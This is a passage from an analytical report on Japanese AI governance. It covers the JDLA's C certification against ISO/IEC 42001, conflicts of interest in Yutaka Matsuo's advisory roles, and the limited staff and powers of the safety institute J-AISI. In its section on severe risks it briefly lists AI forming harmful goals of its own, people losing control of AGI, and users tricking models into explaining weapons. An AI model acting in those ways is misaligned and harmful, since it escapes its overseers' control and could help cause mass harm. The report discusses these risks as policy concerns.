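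The audit firm EY ShinNihon (2026) began selling advice on C certification on 11 September 2026. The consulting firm IGPI, an early recipient, announced its certificate on 4 August in *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026). Kawakami of IGPI was a JDLA director in 2021 but is not on the current board, and there is no sign that IGPI received special treatment.

#### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

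ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It asks for considerably more than C certification does.

| | C certification | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation needs | The four criteria | A full management system, with policies, clear responsibilities, risk management, internal audits, management reviews and continual improvement |
| Who awards the certificate | The JDLA | Separate certification bodies |
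| Outside check on the certifier | None in Matsuo's account | Accreditation, in Japan by ISMS-AC |

ISMS-AC, the Japanese body that accredits certifiers of management systems, has covered AI since July 2025. According to Tetsuya Gunji's *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (2026), it became a separate organisation in 2018 to strengthen its independence and impartiality. The Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42006* (2026) has been a national standard for bodies that certify AI management since 20 August 2026.

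Neither certificate shows that a particular AI product works well. The employer in the example above could list its hiring tool, assess the risks and earn C certification while the tool still ranked applicants unfairly. Shimpo wants to combine product certification with management system certification, which would help solve this problem.

#### The objection about members' clients

An obvious objection to C certification, though no critic appears to have published it, is that the JDLA is certifying its own members' clients. Members pay the association dues, and some now earn money by preparing applicants for its review. Rejecting many applicants would make those members' services look worse. The JDLA nevertheless describes the scheme as third-party certification. Its own study group had taken a different position in 2021, when Ema said that no single organisation could build a certification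 scheme that assures users. She wanted Japanese and foreign organisations to work on one with certification bodies.

Some commercial ties remain under ISO/IEC 42001. EY ShinNihon also advises companies on preparing for that standard, and another EY firm, Ernst & Young CertifyPoint, certifies against it. But under the ISO system, an outside accreditor can check how a certifier handles such conflicts of interest.

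The best defence of a light scheme is that it reaches organisations that would otherwise do nothing. Matsuo said large companies were ahead on AI governance, and he wanted as many companies as possible to take part, whatever their size. A small firm that would never pay for a full ISO audit may be willing to list its AI tools and put someone in charge of them. EY ShinNihon presents the certificate as a first step towards the ISO standard. Matsuo also thinks certified companies will be better able to explain themselves to customers if something goes wrong.

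This is a good reason to keep the criteria short, but it does not explain why the JDLA has to review its own members' work. The association could keep the four criteria and have outside reviewers make the final decision. It could also let organisations apply without hiring a member consultancy, which would make the scheme cheaper for the small firms the JDLA most wants to reach.

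## The case that severe risks and conflicts of interest get too little attention

The critics discussed below write about the government and its plans, but none names the JDLA. The case against the association is therefore an inference from its publications, its board and its chairman's statements. The first argument is that the people who shape Japanese AI policy neglect the risk of catastrophic harm, for example from AI-aided weapons or AI systems that people can no longer control. The second is that Matsuo advises the state on AI while leading an industry body and sitting on the boards of companies that profit when more people use AI.

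### Critics of the government

*Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025), an editorial in the national newspaper The Yomiuri Shimbun, criticized the outline of the first Basic Plan that the government had just compiled. In the outline, the government urged people to try AI and admitted that many felt uneasy about it. The newspaper said the outline had too few concrete measures to deal with the risks, and it called for new legislation on fake images. It warned that the government would not win the public over by downplaying the dangers.

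The editorial lists four dangers: fraudulent investment adverts using celebrities' faces, sexual images based on photos of children, job losses and a decline in people's ability to think. It does not mention weapons or loss of control. It shows real dissatisfaction with adoption-first policy, but the government could meet all the editorial's demands and still have no plan for a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon.

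In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Tagui Ichikawa compared Japan's 2022 AI strategy with those that other countries announced between 2020 and 2022, and found that Japan's mentioned governance far less often. Even the chapters on risk in Japan's various strategy documents began with the country's "international contribution". Ichikawa concluded that the government cared more about making its rules compatible with those of other countries than about reducing risks at home.

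Counting mentions is a crude test because ministries had published separate AI guidelines in 2017 and 2019. The comparison is also out of date, since the mid-2026 draft of the second Basic Plan has a governance section of about three pages, roughly as long as its section on speeding up adoption.

Ichikawa separates ordinary social harms, such as unsafe products, from the fear that AI will develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and threaten human survival. AGI usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. According to Ichikawa, the government prefers soft law mainly because the Japanese are more optimistic than people in the West and do not share this fear of AGI.

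Surveys cast doubt on the claim that the Japanese public is optimistic about AI, and therefore on using that optimism to justify light rules. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* draws on an international poll whose roughly 1,000 Japanese respondents were very pessimistic about AI, especially compared with people elsewhere in Asia. In a 2023 poll, around 70% of respondents wanted stricter regulation of AI development. They worried mostly about jobs, privacy, copyright and unreliable information, so Ichikawa may still be right that few Japanese people fear human extinction.

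Some people in Japan do raise the more severe risks. In June 2026, the government received 8,774 comments in five days on its draft of the second Basic Plan. The official summary of the comments begins with the view that AI now makes chains of decisions on its own, so Japan must limit the risks while it adopts the technology. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's 2026 survey of AI research also lists severe risks, including users who trick a model into explaining how to make weapons or poisons, AI that forms harmful goals of its own, and superintelligence.

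Japan also has researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One is Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN, a representative director of the AI Alignment Network. Takahashi and Matsuo both belong to an AI council at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, according to the ministry's roster from March 2025, and Takahashi and Ema both belong to its subgroup on AI governance. Officials have therefore not excluded alignment researchers. But the roster does not show what anyone said, and the Study Group had no member from the Network.

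Ichikawa also argues that soft law can reduce accidental harm, especially from large companies, but that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and malicious people ignore them. This point matters more for catastrophic risk than the count of mentions, because the people who ignore guidelines include anyone who wants to build a weapon. Criminal law applies to that person, but it does not require developers to test whether their models would help.

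### Severe risks in the JDLA's own material

By 2018, soon after its founding, the JDLA had a public policy committee under Ema to examine AI's social and ethical problems and developments abroad. According to JDLA (2018), its sessions for members covered changes to copyright law, European rules on profiling and the debates at the Partnership on AI, an international forum of companies and researchers. These are sensible topics for companies that handle data, though two of the three concern legal compliance.

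A beginner's e-book by Marina Sakaguchi, which the JDLA published in 2020, opens by asking whether AI will take people's jobs and whether it will become cleverer than them, questions readers may have seen in the news. It then turns to face recognition on phones, smart speakers, shopping recommendations and delivery times. This is a reasonable way to reassure a nervous beginner, but the second question deserves an answer too. JDLA's *Association activities* describes a similar approach in the association's work on public understanding.

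JDLA's study group on AI governance began in July 2020 with the aim of helping people build trustworthy AI systems, according to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #5* (2021). But the "ecosystem" it proposed in JDLA's *Histories* (2021) relies on bodies such as insurers and accident investigators. These work well for harms that a society can compensate and learn from, such as a crash or a biased decision. They are much less useful for harms too large to allow even once, which call for checks before release.

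The material above dates mainly from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few trade bodies were discussing AI-aided weapons. The newer C certification is therefore a fairer test of the association's attention to severe risks. Its four criteria, as Matsuo describes them, require an organisation to assess its AI risks but do not specify which ones. An applicant could pass by considering only data leaks and bias, without asking its supplier about weapons misuse.

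The G test's syllabus would be the most important evidence, because so many people have taken the test. It is unclear whether the current syllabus covers weapons misuse, loss of control or alignment. If it does, the JDLA has probably introduced more Japanese business people to these subjects than any other organization, and the charge of neglect would be much weaker.

### The Study Group's interim report

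Matsuo and Ryutaro Okada both belonged to the Study Group, so its interim report of February 2025 is relevant to the charge that severe risks get too little attention, even though officials drafted it. The report mentions such risks several times. Its introduction warns that people could use AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. A later passage says that large networks of AI systems could behave unexpectedly and throw society into confusion.

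The report also has a table of fourteen risks and the main Japanese laws that apply to each. It lists at least one law for thirteen of them, including deepfakes, faulty products and the carbon emissions from training AI. It lists "none" for the remaining risk, which is that people lose control of AGI and society falls into chaos.

The report's recommendations do not mention AGI by name. The report leaves further measures on weapons and cyberattacks to the relevant ministries and sets no deadline. It also says the government should consider rules for AI likely to cause serious harm to life, public safety or national security, depending on how severe the risk is.

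This approach can be fairly defended. Planning against chemical weapons is a job for security officials, who can use secret information, and a panel of professors, lawyers and company representatives could add little. The group also had a good reason for not judging models by size, since developers had begun to make smaller models that were very capable.

But that argument only counts against one way of choosing which models to test. It does not show that testing should be optional. The ministries can plan for an attack, but the developer can best find out early whether its model would help an attacker. The Study Group identified a gap in the law but left it open.

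### Matsuo's stated views

Matsuo discussed the dangers of AI at a roundtable in April 2024, while he was chairing the AI Strategy Council. The Japan Economic Foundation published the discussion in its magazine, *Japan SPOTLIGHT*. The moderator first asked about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo preferred to start with the many industrial uses of existing AI.

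The moderator later raised concerns about jobs, social stability and security. Matsuo replied that developers needed to be clearer about their training data and that researchers should work on guardrails against output that could lead to danger or discrimination. Guardrails are relevant to weapons misuse, but he did not mention weapons. He called Japan's response to AI "very impressive" and ended by saying the current policy was very good.

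Matsuo's fullest recent statement is *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense* (Matsuo, 2025), an essay for investors in SoftBank Group's 2025 report. He supports SoftBank's pursuit of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, and its investment in OpenAI. He finds the strategic ambitions of Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, "compelling and inspiring". The only specific AI risk he names is the spread of misinformation.

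In the essay, Matsuo argues that clear rules on privacy, security, transparency and accountability would make people more confident about using AI, and he approves of the AI Promotion Act for this reason. He also rejects the idea that managing risk slows innovation. The essay appeared in an investor report, which would be an unusual place to discuss human extinction.

Still, a company that sets out to build superintelligence should tell its shareholders what could go wrong. Matsuo also praises OpenAI for releasing models quickly and improving them in response to the market, and thinks caution slows Google down. Anyone worried about catastrophic risk would want more caution before a release.

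Matsuo chairs the panel that advises on Japan's AI law, and he could naturally have discussed severe risks in both the roundtable and the essay. At the 2024 roundtable he chose a different topic, and in the 2025 essay he wrote about superintelligence as a business goal. These are a small sample of what he has said, so they don't prove that he dismisses severe risks.

### J-AISI and the other replies

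Defenders can reply that the JDLA does not need to cover severe risks because that is the job of J-AISI, the government's AI safety institute. Since starting work in February 2024, J-AISI has published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It released a free evaluation tool in September 2025 and takes part in joint tests with similar institutes abroad.

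Most of this work is about making everyday AI reliable. The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), defines AI safety as covering fairness, privacy, security and transparency, along with physical, psychological and economic harm. The working groups with industry deal with robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking AI against standards). As of March 2026, J-AISI was still planning to start building third-party evaluation facilities, which would lead to tests of how people could misuse the most advanced models.

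It was also small, with about 30 full-time and part-time staff:

| Body | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| J-AISI | 30 |
| US institute (CAISI) | 60 |
| EU AI Office | 60 |
| UK institute | 200 |

The first Basic Plan promised to double J-AISI's staff immediately. That would bring it level with the American and European bodies but leave it at less than a third of the British institute's size. Money and posts may not be enough, because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what J-AISI can offer them. J-AISI also says it is hard to respond quickly because it has several layers of governance and many partner organisations with different rules for handling information.

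J-AISI's powers are weaker still. It studies evaluation methods and standards, and helps ministries under their direction. Its stated role does not allow it to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, so it depends on cooperation. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. In the second, the two parties agreed to exchange views on safety evaluation and cybersecurity, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). The published summary does not mention access to unreleased models. The government's review of the AI Promotion Act could change J-AISI's powers. Until it does, J-AISI's existence is a good reason for the JDLA not to build its own testing laboratory, but it does little to justify ignoring the subject.

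Another reply is that most JDLA members use AI or build products with it rather than develop the most advanced models, which is probably true. A municipal member such as Mitoyo has no influence over how OpenAI trains a model. But the JDLA's board includes the president of OpenAI Japan and a senior director at NVIDIA, whose chips many developers use, so the association can question them directly about severe risks. It could also tell its members which safety tests to ask about before buying a model, which would give developers a commercial reason to run those tests.

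Matsuo's seat on the UN's scientific panel is the weakest of the replies. UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the panel to improve scientific understanding of AI's risks and opportunities, so he will probably have to consider severe risks there. But he joined after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act. He also holds the seat personally, and it does not change what the JDLA teaches or certifies.

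### Public adviser, industry chairman and company director

Matsuo's roles would raise questions about conflicts of interest even if he and the JDLA paid close attention to severe risks. The JDLA has members that sell AI, but his seat on SoftBank Group's board is the most serious conflict. In the investor essay, Matsuo describes his job as balancing Son's ambition with careful scrutiny from the shareholders' point of view. Those shareholders have a large stake in OpenAI's success. A legal duty to test advanced models before release would take OpenAI time and money, and Matsuo's panels have had to consider how far Japan should regulate such models. When he chairs them, the public needs him to ask whether the duty would make people safer, even though SoftBank's shareholders would want to know its cost.

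In February 2025, events involving Matsuo's two roles fell one day apart. SoftBank and OpenAI announced a partnership on 3 February, according to CSIS, and Matsuo asked the Study Group to accept its interim report the next day. There is no sign that the partnership affected the text, and the group had settled on its approach well before then.

In a smaller case, ABEJA gave evidence to the Study Group on 10 September 2024, and its co-founder Ryutaro Okada attended that meeting as a member of the group. It is unclear whether Okada still owns ABEJA shares, which would have given Okada a financial interest in a witness.

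#### Disclosure and recusal

The interim report contains no rules on when members must disclose an interest or step aside from a discussion, though the government may have such rules in other documents. The report's membership lists do not reliably disclose interests, because they include company posts for some people and omit them for others. For example, Okamoto and Naganuma are each listed under both an association and a company, while Matsuo is listed only as a professor.

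SoftBank and the university both publicly list his other positions, and many people in Japanese AI policy know him as the JDLA's chairman. But an ordinary reader of the report would see an academic as chair and have no reason to look for other affiliations.

#### Whether scarce expertise justifies the overlap

The usual defence of advisers with business ties is that Japan has few people who understand AI well, and most of them work with companies. There is good evidence of a shortage inside government. Ichikawa writes that only two ministries have real expertise in AI, and that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy, relies on staff on short transfers from them. Excluding all advisers with business ties would leave officials with even less technical advice, and they would lose some that is valuable because it comes from people who have built AI products.

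The shortage of experts is a strong reason to have Matsuo on the panels but a weaker reason to have him chair them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' AI council has a different chair, Osamu Sudo of Chuo University, and its vice-chair, Susumu Hirano, also sat on the Study Group. Either might have business ties too, so the government would need to check them in the same way. The shortage does not explain why the report leaves out Matsuo's company posts, since adding them would take one line.

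Defenders can also argue that other members could challenge a chair who favoured industry. The Study Group included lawyers, J-AISI's director and Yuka Kakinuma of the consumer advisers' association. However, Kakinuma was one of fourteen members, and the smaller AI Strategy Council had a lawyer but no consumer representative.

As J-AISI's director and the Study Group's deputy chair, Akiko Murakami was the obvious person to balance Matsuo. But according to slides she prepared for a talk, she has been an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan throughout her time at J-AISI, and became one at its parent company in April 2025. The Study Group's membership list gives only her J-AISI post. Her interests differ from Matsuo's, since an insurer may have to pay when AI causes an accident and so has reason to care about safety. At the 2024 roundtable, though, she took a similar position to his, saying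 that not using AI was itself a risk and that ideally the government would issue guidelines and keep updating them instead of passing a law.

Supporters of faster adoption also have reason to want better disclosure. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that the Japanese public's low trust in government and business may carry over to the technology they promote. People who already distrust these institutions are unlikely to be reassured when they learn from a newspaper, rather than from the government, that the government's chief AI adviser is a director of SoftBank. The government could publish every member's company posts and shareholdings alongside the minutes. It could also have someone without a stake in AI developers chair any discussion of the developers' legal duties, and Matsuo could still advise as a member.
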